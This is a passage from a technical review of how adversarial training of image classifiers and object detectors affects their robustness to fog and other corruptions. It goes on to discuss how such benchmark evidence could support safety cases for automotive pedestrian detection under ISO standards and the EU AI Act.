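AdvProp, which lost only 0.3 points on fog in Kireev and colleagues' tests, normalises clean and attacked images separately. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value z to

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a batch of images, and γ and β are learned. Attacked images tend to produce different means and standard deviations from clean ones. Suppose a value averages 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In a mixed batch with equal numbers of each, μ is 2.5 and σ about 1.12, so a typical clean image gets a normalised value of −0.45 instead of 0. The layers that follow then have to work with a compromise that fits neither group.

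AdvProp avoids this compromise as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images, using the normalisation settings for attacked images.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images with those settings.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images with a separate set of settings.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights, most of which both groups share.

At test time, the network uses only the settings for clean images. It performs only slightly worse in fog, even though it learned from adversarial examples. The larger loss from ordinary adversarial training may therefore come mostly from using one set of normalisation settings for both clean and attacked images.

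The finished network may not resist attacks, because training never minimises the loss on attacked images under the settings the network uses in operation. A developer would have to test its robustness separately.

### Restoring the use of high frequencies

If adversarial training makes networks neglect fine detail, another remedy is to make them use it again. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, add a small module after the network's first convolutional layer. The module works as follows:

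1. Use a fixed filter to estimate the high-frequency part of the internal features.
2. From this, compute a map A with a value between 0 and 1 at every position.
3. Multiply the features by A to get a high-frequency share, and by 1 − A to get a low-frequency share.
4. Pass the high-frequency share through three small convolutional layers and add the result to the low-frequency share.

An extra loss term penalizes the map when it puts too little weight on high frequencies. Training is otherwise ordinary adversarial training.

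On CIFAR-10, the module raised clean accuracy from 85.2% to 85.9%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, from 51.7% to 53.8%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 2.9. When the module was combined with another form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.7 points. The module thus slightly improves adversarial robustness, but its effect on clean accuracy is small and inconsistent.

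Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network on each share alone. Clean accuracy was 76.5% with the high-frequency share, 78.5% with the low-frequency share, and 80.2% with the unmodified features. Multiplying features by a map doesn't cleanly separate frequencies, so the "high-frequency" share still contains low-frequency content. The similar accuracies therefore may not mean that high frequencies carry nearly as much usable information as low ones.

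These tests measured accuracy on clean and attacked images, but not on images with fog or low contrast. The experiments with frequency penalties give little reason to expect a large recovery on those corruptions. Chan and colleagues pushed models towards high frequencies and gained at most a little accuracy on fog. A strong preference for low frequencies did little harm to Krishnamachari and colleagues' models, so reversing that preference may not undo the losses.

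Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, try to keep high frequencies when a network shrinks its internal feature maps. They split each map into one low-frequency and three high-frequency parts with the Haar wavelet transform, then average the four. For a block of four neighbouring values a, b, c and d, the parts are

$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad \frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

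Their average is a/2, so the operation keeps one value in four and halves it, which is much simpler than the description suggests. On CIFAR-10, the method and a well-tuned version of ordinary adversarial training both reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Under PGD, the method reached 54.8% and ordinary adversarial training reached 54.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Training on learned weather

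A more direct approach is to replace the small pixel change in adversarial training with the condition of interest. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops this idea under the name model-based robust deep learning. A separate network G first learns a model of natural variation from example images. Given a clear photograph x and a setting δ, it produces the same scene with, for instance, snow. The classifier then trains on

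$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,G(x,\delta),y)\right]$$

This resembles ordinary adversarial training, except that δ controls the weather instead of individual pixel values, and Δ is the range of allowed settings. The trainer can search for the worst setting by following the gradient, or try several at random and keep the one with the highest loss. A simpler version trains on random settings without looking for the worst.

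The gain can be large when the test condition matches the model. In the traffic-sign tests in *From Snow to Rain*, methods of this kind beat ordinary adversarial training and the other baselines by roughly 10 to 20 points in the most severe weather. This objective does not include pixel attacks, so a developer would have to measure any robustness to them.

The results also depend on how realistic G is. Yin and colleagues' fog noise matched the frequencies of fog but not its appearance, and training on it made accuracy in fog worse. A learned model avoids this mistake because it copies the look of real examples, but it needs those examples to learn from. For medical, satellite and artistic images, Robey learned the variation with MUNIT, a network that translates pictures from one style to another. Robey also tested whether a model learned on one dataset could be used on another, which would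 help when examples of a condition are scarce.

### Fine-tuning on blur or noise is not adversarial training

Some papers use "adversarial" for training that involves no attack. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for fine-tuning on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. This is ordinary augmentation, because the procedure doesn't search for the change that most increases the model's loss.

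Fine-tuning on 10,000 heavily blurred images raised a vision transformer's accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Accuracy on noisy images hardly changed, and models trained on noise gained almost nothing on blur. Accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same. Augmentation with one corruption may therefore do little for the others, whereas AutoAugment's varied operations helped on average across the benchmark.

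Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption because a blurred picture contains mostly low frequencies, while Yin and colleagues call it high-frequency because blurring changes the fine detail. A reader who combined the two papers without noticing this difference could reach the opposite conclusion about which corruptions a method helps with.

### Model size, data and architecture

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models with ordinary training to find out whether size or data matters more. They too use "adversarial" broadly. Their tests cover random color changes, two kinds of geometric overlay, added objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, without any gradient-based attacks. The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, averaged over the six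 categories. Their joint fit is

$$\text{failure rate (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

By this formula, a model with twice as many parameters fails 3.8 percentage points less often, while doubling the training images changes the failure rate by only 0.14 points. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the failure rate to data size alone, a tenfold increase in images seemed to lower it by 3.2 points, but much of that drop arose because larger models usually train on more images.

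The fit leaves out data quality and training method, and both seem important. DINOv2-G, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had a failure rate of 10.3%, compared with the formula's prediction of about 20%. Two of the SigLIP models did slightly worse than DINOv2-G despite training on roughly 155 times as many images, so the number of images alone is a poor guide to robustness.

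*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies models that do undergo adversarial training. It takes 40 pre-trained networks and fine-tunes them on six small datasets with attacks at 4/255, using two different losses and three fine-tuning schedules. One loss is the usual one on attacked images. The other, called TRADES, adds the loss on the clean image x to a penalty for giving the attacked image x′ a different answer:

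$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

KL measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and β sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES did better overall, especially with large networks.

The amount of fine-tuning made the biggest difference in the study. Averaged over clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions, the best network reached about 66% accuracy after 50 passes through the data with all weights trained. The best results were about 41% after five passes and 43% when only the final layer was trained. Larger networks also did better. The best network was a large convolutional network with ordinary supervised pre-training on a big labelled version of ImageNet.

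Adversarial pre-training was most useful when little compute was available for fine-tuning. Networks with adversarial pre-training took the top three places on both of the schedules that used less compute, but on the full schedule the best of them came ninth out of 80. This differs from the result for CLIP, where pre-training with attacks clearly beat fine-tuning with them. ΔCLIP was adversarially pre-trained on far more varied data than these networks, and it was tested zero-shot instead of being fine-tuned for each task. The study's scores can't show whether any of these choices prevents losses in fog, because they combine results on clean, attacked and corrupted images, and fog isn't among the 11 corruptions.

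Fine-tuning on clean images alone can also change a model's robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested a vision transformer against attacks at ε = 1/255 as it learned new tasks this way. On a dataset of 256 object types, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% early in fine-tuning, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy reached 90%. Accuracy on images from other domains, such as sketches, followed clean accuracy, so a developer who measured only those two could miss the drop in accuracy under attack.

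Of the factors in these studies, model size has the most consistent support, because larger models did better with both standard and adversarial training. But size doesn't eliminate the losses from adversarial training. ConvNext-L, one of the largest networks in ARES-Bench, still did much worse on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C after adversarial training. A larger adversarially trained network may outperform a smaller standard one and still do worse than a standard network of its own size.

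## How far benchmark results carry over to real operation

Most of the evidence on fog so far comes from classifiers that name the main object in a photograph with computer-generated fog. A car's perception component has to locate many objects at different distances in real fog, and someone may attack it in those conditions. Applying these results to cars therefore requires knowing how closely benchmark fog resembles real fog, whether detectors respond to adversarial training as classifiers do, and how much protection against attacks survives on degraded images.

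### Synthetic fog and real fog

The random cloud in ImageNet-C's fog images does not depend on how far away things are. In real fog, distance matters a lot. Droplets scatter away part of the light coming from an object and scatter daylight into the camera, and both effects build up along the line of sight. The standard physical model, Koschmieder's law, gives the brightness of a point at distance d as

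$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\left(1-e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where J is the point's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β is larger for denser fog. Suppose β is 0.03 per metre, which means a visibility of about 100 metres. A pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast, while one 100 metres away keeps 5%. Benchmark fog treats the two alike, apart from chance differences in where the cloud is thick. Its severity levels therefore don't correspond to a visibility in metres, which would be a natural way for an ODD to limit fog.

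In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that cope with synthetic weather also cope with real weather. They used semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on, all trained on a set of ordinary driving images called Cityscapes. They scored the models on Cityscapes images with the 15 common corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. For each class, the score is the area where prediction and truth overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers.

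| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that scores in synthetic fog explain only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. Synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent photograph of frost over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that models may process this similarly to fog.

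They conclude from the high overall correlation that synthetic corruptions are a reliable way to compare models, and that researchers don't need to collect photographs of real bad weather. Their own results for fog and night don't support this. A high correlation means only that the same models tend to do well on both tests. It doesn't show how much accuracy a model will lose in real weather. The study also tested only one severity, and *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* found that even large pre-trained models can be robust at one severity but not at another.

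Adversarial training harms performance most consistently in synthetic fog, but synthetic fog is one of the poorest guides to real conditions. The loss in real fog could be smaller or larger than in the benchmarks. There is still good reason to expect a loss, because real fog reduces contrast, and adversarially trained ImageNet networks also performed very badly when only the contrast changed.

### Adversarial training on photographs of real weather

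*OOD-CV* (2021) is a more direct test. It contains internet photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and bicycles, sorted by what makes them unusual. The table gives a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy after different kinds of training. One of these, style transfer, repaints training images with artistic textures.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Unusual weather | Unusual background | Unusual object shape | Unusual 3D pose |
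|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 69.2 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| Adversarial | 83.7 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 72.1 | 71.6 |
| Style transfer | 86.4 | 73.6 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
| AugMix | 87.6 | 75.2 | 82.6 | 73.0 | 73.3 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy in unusual weather by 3.4 points, even though it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also improved a network that estimates which way an object is facing, from 49.5% to 50.9% in unusual weather. AugMix did better on both tasks, with 75.2% on the first and 55.6% on the second.

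This evidence is encouraging but limited. The weather score pools all conditions, so gains in snow or rain could offset a loss in fog. Each combination of object and condition has only about 50 images, and the standard network's accuracy on unusual shapes varied by about 2 points between training runs. The small gain on unusual backgrounds doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, because the classifiers received images cropped to the object.

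Real photographs taken in different weather also usually differ in other ways. *CNS-Bench* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary *OOD-CV* images and compared its accuracy on the real weather photographs with its accuracy on generated images of gradually worsening weather. The network did better on the generated images, which the paper attributes to other difficulties in the real photographs. Generated images make it easier to isolate the effect of worsening weather, but a good score on them may overstate performance outdoors.

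### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. Bad weather can affect detection more than classification. In *OOD-CV-v2* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), unusual weather lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 83.9% to 71.5%, a relative loss of 15%, and a detector's mAP from 40.6 to 28.3, a relative loss of 30%. When the object also had an unusual pose, the classifier's accuracy was 51.4% and the detector's mAP was 8.9. An operational design domain (ODD) may allow both conditions at once, so testing each separately could badly underestimate the risk.

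*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adapts AdvProp to object detectors, in a method called Det-AdvProp. A detector has one loss for classifying objects and another for placing boxes around them. Attacking the sum of the two is less effective because they can push pixels in conflicting directions. Det-AdvProp therefore makes one attacked image that raises the classification loss and another that raises the box loss, and keeps whichever gives the higher total loss. The rest of the training works as in AdvProp.

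Chen and colleagues trained six sizes of the EfficientDet detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on COCO-C, which applies the 15 common corruptions to COCO images at five severities. The table gives mAP scores.

| Detector | COCO, standard | COCO, Det-AdvProp | COCO-C, standard | COCO-C, Det-AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 (smallest) | 34.3 | 34.0 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
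| D1 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 |
| D5 (largest) | 51.3 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 |

Training detectors with Det-AdvProp improved their scores on all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, with the largest gains on noise. This is better than the classification results suggest, since an AdvProp classifier lost 8 points on contrast. But the best detector still lost about a third of its score under the corruptions. Chen and colleagues designed Det-AdvProp to improve accuracy, so these results don't show how a detector trained to withstand attacks would do in fog.

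Another of their experiments gives a reason not to use a classifier's test results as evidence about a detector. Developers usually build a detector by fine-tuning a pre-trained classifier. AdvProp had lowered one classifier's mCE on ImageNet-C by 6.1 points, but the detector fine-tuned from it did no better on COCO-C than one fine-tuned from a standard classifier. Fine-tuning might also remove a classifier's weaknesses, but the experiment didn't test this.

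Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) used *COCO-O*, a set of 6,782 internet images of COCO objects in bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handicrafts, to test RobustDet, a detector trained on both clean and attacked images to resist attacks. RobustDet scored 31.0 mAP on COCO and 13.7 on COCO-O, compared with 42.0 and 18.7 for the standard version of the same detector. Each detector kept about 44% of its COCO score, so RobustDet's lower score on COCO-O is in line with its lower accuracy on COCO. Det-AdvProp again did slightly better than standard training, with 22.9 against 22.0.

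RobustDet's results resemble those for classifiers on ObjectNet, where lower clean accuracy explained most of the loss. However, the comparison averages over six kinds of image, only one of which is weather. Neither study reports how an attack-resistant detector performs in real fog, which would be the most relevant result for the pedestrian detector in the earlier example.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors against both attacks and corruptions, and scores each model by its worst result instead of its average. For detectors, the corruptions include a "3D" version of fog. Attacks at ε = 8/255 made almost all the segmentation models fail completely. Segmentation models that better resisted weaker ℓ2 attacks also tended to handle corruptions better, but the link was not strong. The paper concludes that developers have to work on each kind of robustness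 separately. Because it compares different published models, it can't show what adversarial training would do to any one of them.

### Attacks on degraded images

A network might resist attacks on clear images and recognise most foggy ones, yet fail when someone attacks a foggy image. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, withstand attacks on such shifted images. Its 23 dataset shifts are the 15 common corruptions, four sets of new images for CIFAR-10 models and four for ImageNet models. Li and colleagues attacked each model on 80 sets of images, including the original test set and every corruption at five severities. Their attack is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives nearly the same results.

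The evaluation also included six unforeseen attacks on the original images. Two use a larger radius or a different norm than in training, and the other four change colors, shift pixels slightly or limit the change by perceptual distance. The table shows the models' average loss of accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with familiar attacks on the original images.

| Training | Models | Loss on shifted images | Loss under unforeseen attacks |
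|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 396 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 56 | 27 | 22 |

Protection against attacks weakens considerably on shifted images. The most robust ImageNet model's accuracy under attack fell from 59.8% on the original images to 23.6% on shifted ones, which is 39% of its original score. Its accuracy without an attack fell from 78.9% to 45.8%, or 58% of the original. Some of the loss under attack is the ordinary loss of accuracy, since an image that a network gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure under one.

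Fog and contrast are again among the worst conditions. The ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models lost 30 points under fog and 32 under contrast, compared with 8 to 12 under the three types of noise. Adversarial training usually helps with noise, but there were exceptions. One method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9. So a developer can't assume that a particular network will behave like the average one.

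Two leading models designed only for corruptions were more accurate than an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on shifted CIFAR-10 images, but almost always failed when those images were attacked. Without an attack, the two models, one of which used Kireev and colleagues' perceptual training method, reached 80.3% and 83.5% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the ResNet-18, which had ordinary adversarial training. Under attack, they scored 0.0% and 0.5%, while the ResNet-18 scored 30.2%.

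### Predicting robustness on shifted images

If robustness on the original test images predicted robustness on shifted ones, developers could do far fewer tests. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line for each shift:

$$R_{\text{shifted}}\approx a\,R_{\text{original}}+b$$

For most shifts, a linear fit to accuracy under attack explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Clean accuracy, by contrast, hardly predicted robustness on shifted CIFAR-10 images.

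Croce and colleagues had already found a positive link in RobustBench, but Li and colleagues consider that analysis too narrow for reliable predictions. It used 39 models, all ResNets or the closely related WideResNets, and three shifts of CIFAR-10. A clear trend among such similar models isn't surprising and might not hold for other designs. Li and colleagues' collection covers many more architectures, training methods and shifts, and includes ImageNet. Testing each corruption separately also shows where the trend is weak, which an average over CIFAR-10-C can hide.

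The larger collection, with 706 models, is better evidence, but it is less varied than its size suggests because Li and colleagues trained more than 500 of the models, many with closely related methods. The ImageNet trend is based on only 56 models.

The trend also fits fog, contrast and noise less closely than most other shifts, so it gives weaker support to claims about weather. The fit loosened further when Li and colleagues left out the worst models, so the exceptions tend to be among the better models, which developers are more likely to use. For fog on ImageNet, the slope a was about 0.1, so a model that gains 10 points of robustness on clear images would gain only about 1 point in fog.

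Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robustness on the original images. They predicted robustness on shifted images of 66% for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, 71% for ℓ2 training and 43% for ImageNet. They infer that further progress with existing methods is unlikely to give high robustness under shift. The exact figures are speculative, because even the best ℓ∞ models reach only 60–71% on the original images, and the lines may not stay straight beyond that. More training data and newer architectures improved robustness on shifted images, but most of the techniques they tested did little to raise it above what the lines predict.

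Robustness to familiar attacks predicted robustness to some unforeseen attacks even less well. For ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, it had almost no correlation with robustness to an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. Croce and colleagues likewise warn that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, because small pixel attacks and the standard corruptions may not represent all realistic threats.

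### Certified models in fog and frost

Attack tests can miss a stronger attack, so some developers prefer mathematical guarantees. Randomised smoothing has a network classify many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It then certifies that no change shorter than a certain ℓ2 radius can alter that answer. The radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

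where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "pedestrian" and 10% "pole". The certified radius is 0.32. If fog changes the split to 60% and 40%, the radius shrinks to 0.06. The certificate for the foggy image is still valid, but it covers much smaller changes. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same within that radius, so a smoothed network can have a valid certificate for a wrong label.

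*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra et al., 2022) measured this effect on CIFAR-10-C. It tested three training methods for smoothed networks and averaged the certified radius over all images, counting a wrong answer as zero. As severity increased, the average radius fell by up to 54%. Low-frequency corruptions (fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast) reduced it much more than noise, pixelation and JPEG compression did. Other robust networks, which carry no certificates, stayed accurate on these images, so the difficulty of the images alone doesn't explain the drop.

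Sun and colleagues also made Fourier heat maps that show the certified radius instead of the error rate. The radius was large when the added wave had a high frequency and small when the frequency was low or middle. This matches the networks' training, since all three methods add Gaussian noise, a high-frequency corruption. A different certification method, which tracks the range of possible values through the network, had the same weakness.

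Their remedy, FourierMix, randomly changes the strengths and positions of the waves in each training image, by similar proportions at every frequency, and trains the network to give consistent answers. It increased the certified radius on several corruption benchmarks. But Sun and colleagues also found that the benchmarks can favor certain frequencies, and they warn that a method that ranks well on one benchmark may still fail on corruptions that benchmark doesn't include.

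## What a safety claim about operating conditions can take from this evidence

The manufacturer of the pedestrian detector in the earlier example has to defend a claim such as "the component detects pedestrians acceptably throughout the ODD". No single experiment can confirm it, so engineers first have to decide which conditions the ODD includes, what counts as acceptable in each, and which test results would show it. Results on adversarial training can then support or undermine individual parts of the claim.

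### From the ODD to test results

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method for this called AMLAS. It has six stages, each of which adds a part of the safety case:

1. Define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate these into requirements on the network.
3. Specify and collect the data.
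4. Train candidate networks and choose one.
5. Verify the chosen network on data that its developers haven't seen.
6. Install it, test it on the vehicle's own hardware and monitor it in use.

Paterson and colleagues' main example is a vehicle that has to obey stop signs. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the network itself, they turn these requirements into a minimum mAP of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. They add a robustness requirement that the network keep this score as rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs vary over stated ranges.

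The first requirement allows poor performance in some conditions, and the robustness requirement closes that gap. If 10% of frames are foggy and the detector finds the sign in 99% of the others, it could find the sign in only 59% of foggy frames and still reach 95% overall.

Video gives a detector several chances to see each object, but this helps less in fog, where an object that is faint in one frame is usually faint in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 5% of frames would miss ten in a row about once in ten trillion tries. Because misses are correlated, long runs are far more likely than that. Fog test results should therefore include how often the detector loses an object for too long, as well as the share of frames it gets right.

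Paterson and colleagues want data for every viable combination of conditions. Their ranges have four levels each for rain, fog and glare and three each for the other features, which makes 1,728 combinations, or about 1.7 million images at 1,000 per combination. Covering every pair of levels, such as dense fog with darkness, is a more modest target because there are only 183 pairs. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a coverage measure of this type to find gaps in test data. Covering pairs can miss combinations of three or more conditions, so engineers still have to add the ones they expect to be dangerous. Paterson and colleagues suggest fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

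For the pedestrian detector, the part of the argument that concerns fog might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The vehicle stops for pedestrians in its path. |
| Component | The detector finds a pedestrian within 40 metres in at least 95% of frames and never loses one for more than half a second. |
| Condition | It does so in daylight fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres. |
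| Data | Recordings from the vehicle's camera in fog of measured visibility, with varied clothing and backgrounds |
| Evidence | Results for the installed network, by visibility and distance |

Clear weather, rain, glare and low light each need their own version of the last three rows. If the detector fails in fog, the claim about the whole ODD is false, even if the other results are good.

The thresholds are the hardest part to justify. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the performance of a careful and competent human driver, but list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. Demonstrating a low miss rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector finds every pedestrian in 300 independent encounters in fog, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true miss rate is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

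### What the standards and EU law require

ISO 34503, the standard for describing ODDs, requires engineers to define an ODD they can test and check how much of it their test scenarios cover. It distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. These may include dense fog even if the ODD doesn't, so the ODD's boundary has to be objective, and the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves the ODD. The "low", "medium" and "high" fog levels in the AMLAS example would be too vague to define that boundary, but a visibility in metres would work. ISO 34503 doesn't specify test procedures, so following it doesn't in itself produce evidence about fog.

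ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise from how a vehicle performs even though nothing in it is broken. It lists a lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions as one cause, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. Under the standard, fog that makes a detector miss a pedestrian is a "triggering condition". Sahu and Carlan point out that the standard requires test data to approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting it.

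ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers networks more directly, though it doesn't go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, and it has sections on defining the range of inputs and on virtual versus physical testing.

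Two of the three documents are due to change. ISO registered a second edition of ISO 21448 as a new project in October 2025 and marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In mid-2026, the published versions were still the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800. The 2023 edition of ISO 34503 remains current.

The EU AI Act regulates accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in one article but treats them as separate properties. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be resilient to errors and faults, and their cybersecurity measures must address adversarial examples. Paragraph 4 of the article extends the resilience requirement to faults and inconsistencies in the environment where the system operates. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness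 from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns distribution shift and would include robustness to weather.

These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026), the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The second date doesn't automatically apply to cars, because the Act as adopted in 2024 applied few of its provisions directly to vehicles under EU type approval and left it to later vehicle legislation to take requirements like those of Article 15 into account.

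### Resisting attacks does not imply tolerating weather

A developer can't infer from a network's resistance to adversarial attacks that it will also withstand fog, even though fog isn't designed to fool it. The attack finds roughly the worst change to an image within a small radius, and fog lies far outside that radius. On CIFAR-10-C, the network that resisted attacks did worse in fog than the one that didn't.

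A mathematical certificate doesn't establish safety under operating conditions either, because it covers the same kind of small change as attack tests. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that certification methods cover only highly restrictive classes of attack and don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

The argument would work if the set of allowed changes included the weather. Paterson and colleagues propose this for stop signs, using a tool called DeepCert. It replaces the limit on pixel changes with a model of fog whose strength can vary, and searches for the strength below which the network classifies every image in the verification set correctly. In their illustrative plot, the detector meets its mean average precision (mAP) requirement up to a strength of 0.5. If fog in normal operation is always weaker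 than 0.5, the developer can argue that the network is robust enough.

This is a claim about fog, but it holds only for the images in the verification set and for fog that looks like the simulated fog. The developer also has to work out what visibility a fog strength of 0.5 corresponds to. For a network too large to verify formally, an ordinary test in fog is a more practical way to support the claim.

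### A better average can hide a worse condition

Average performance can improve while performance on some corruptions gets worse, as happened on CIFAR-10-C after adversarial training. Caution is warranted more generally because, according to the National Academies, machine learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by allowing more errors on rare cases to reduce errors on common ones.

The benchmark average is also the wrong one for a safety case, since it counts every corruption equally and leaves out clear images. A vehicle spends most of its time in some conditions and little in others. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore base their estimates on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. If condition c has a share w_c of operation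 and the network's error rate in it is e_c, the overall error rate is

$$E=\sum_c w_c\,e_c$$

Suppose a system spends 80% of its operation in clear conditions, 10% in fog and 10% with heavy sensor noise. The table applies these invented shares to the CIFAR-10-C error rates, using shot noise to represent sensor noise. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | Share | Error, standard | Error, adversarial | Contribution, standard | Contribution, adversarial |
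|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 3.74 | 12.75 | 2.99 | 10.20 |
| Fog | 10 | 10.03 | 27.37 | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Noise | 10 | 32.27 | 17.25 | 3.23 | 1.72 |
| Total | 100 | | | 7.22 | 14.66 |

The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors overall, even though it has the better average on the benchmark. Most of the difference comes from clear images, which make up 80% of operation and on which its accuracy is 9 points lower.

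With more noise, the result can go the other way. Keep fog at 10% and let n be the share of noise, so that clear conditions make up 0.9 − n. Adversarial training adds 9.01 points of error in clear conditions and 17.34 in fog, and removes 15.02 in noise. The two networks are equal when

$$9.01\,(0.9-n)+17.34\times 0.1=15.02\,n$$

which gives n ≈ 0.41. Adversarial training lowers the overall error rate only if noise makes up more than about 41% of operation. A camera used mainly at night might come close to that, but the detector would still make almost three times as many mistakes in fog.

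Some errors also do more harm than others. Abrecht and colleagues define risk as exposure times severity and note that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much as frequent, milder ones. Suppose noise makes up 50% of operation, fog 10% and clear conditions 40%. The adversarially trained network then has the lower error rate, 16.5% against 18.6%. But the standard network is again the safer choice if a mistake in fog is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as other mistakes, perhaps because other drivers also see the pedestrian late.

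These numbers illustrate the weighting and are not an estimate for any vehicle. CIFAR-10-C contains tiny images, and its fog figure gives five severity levels equal weight, whereas light fog may be much more common than dense fog on a real road. A developer would have to measure both the shares and the error rates.

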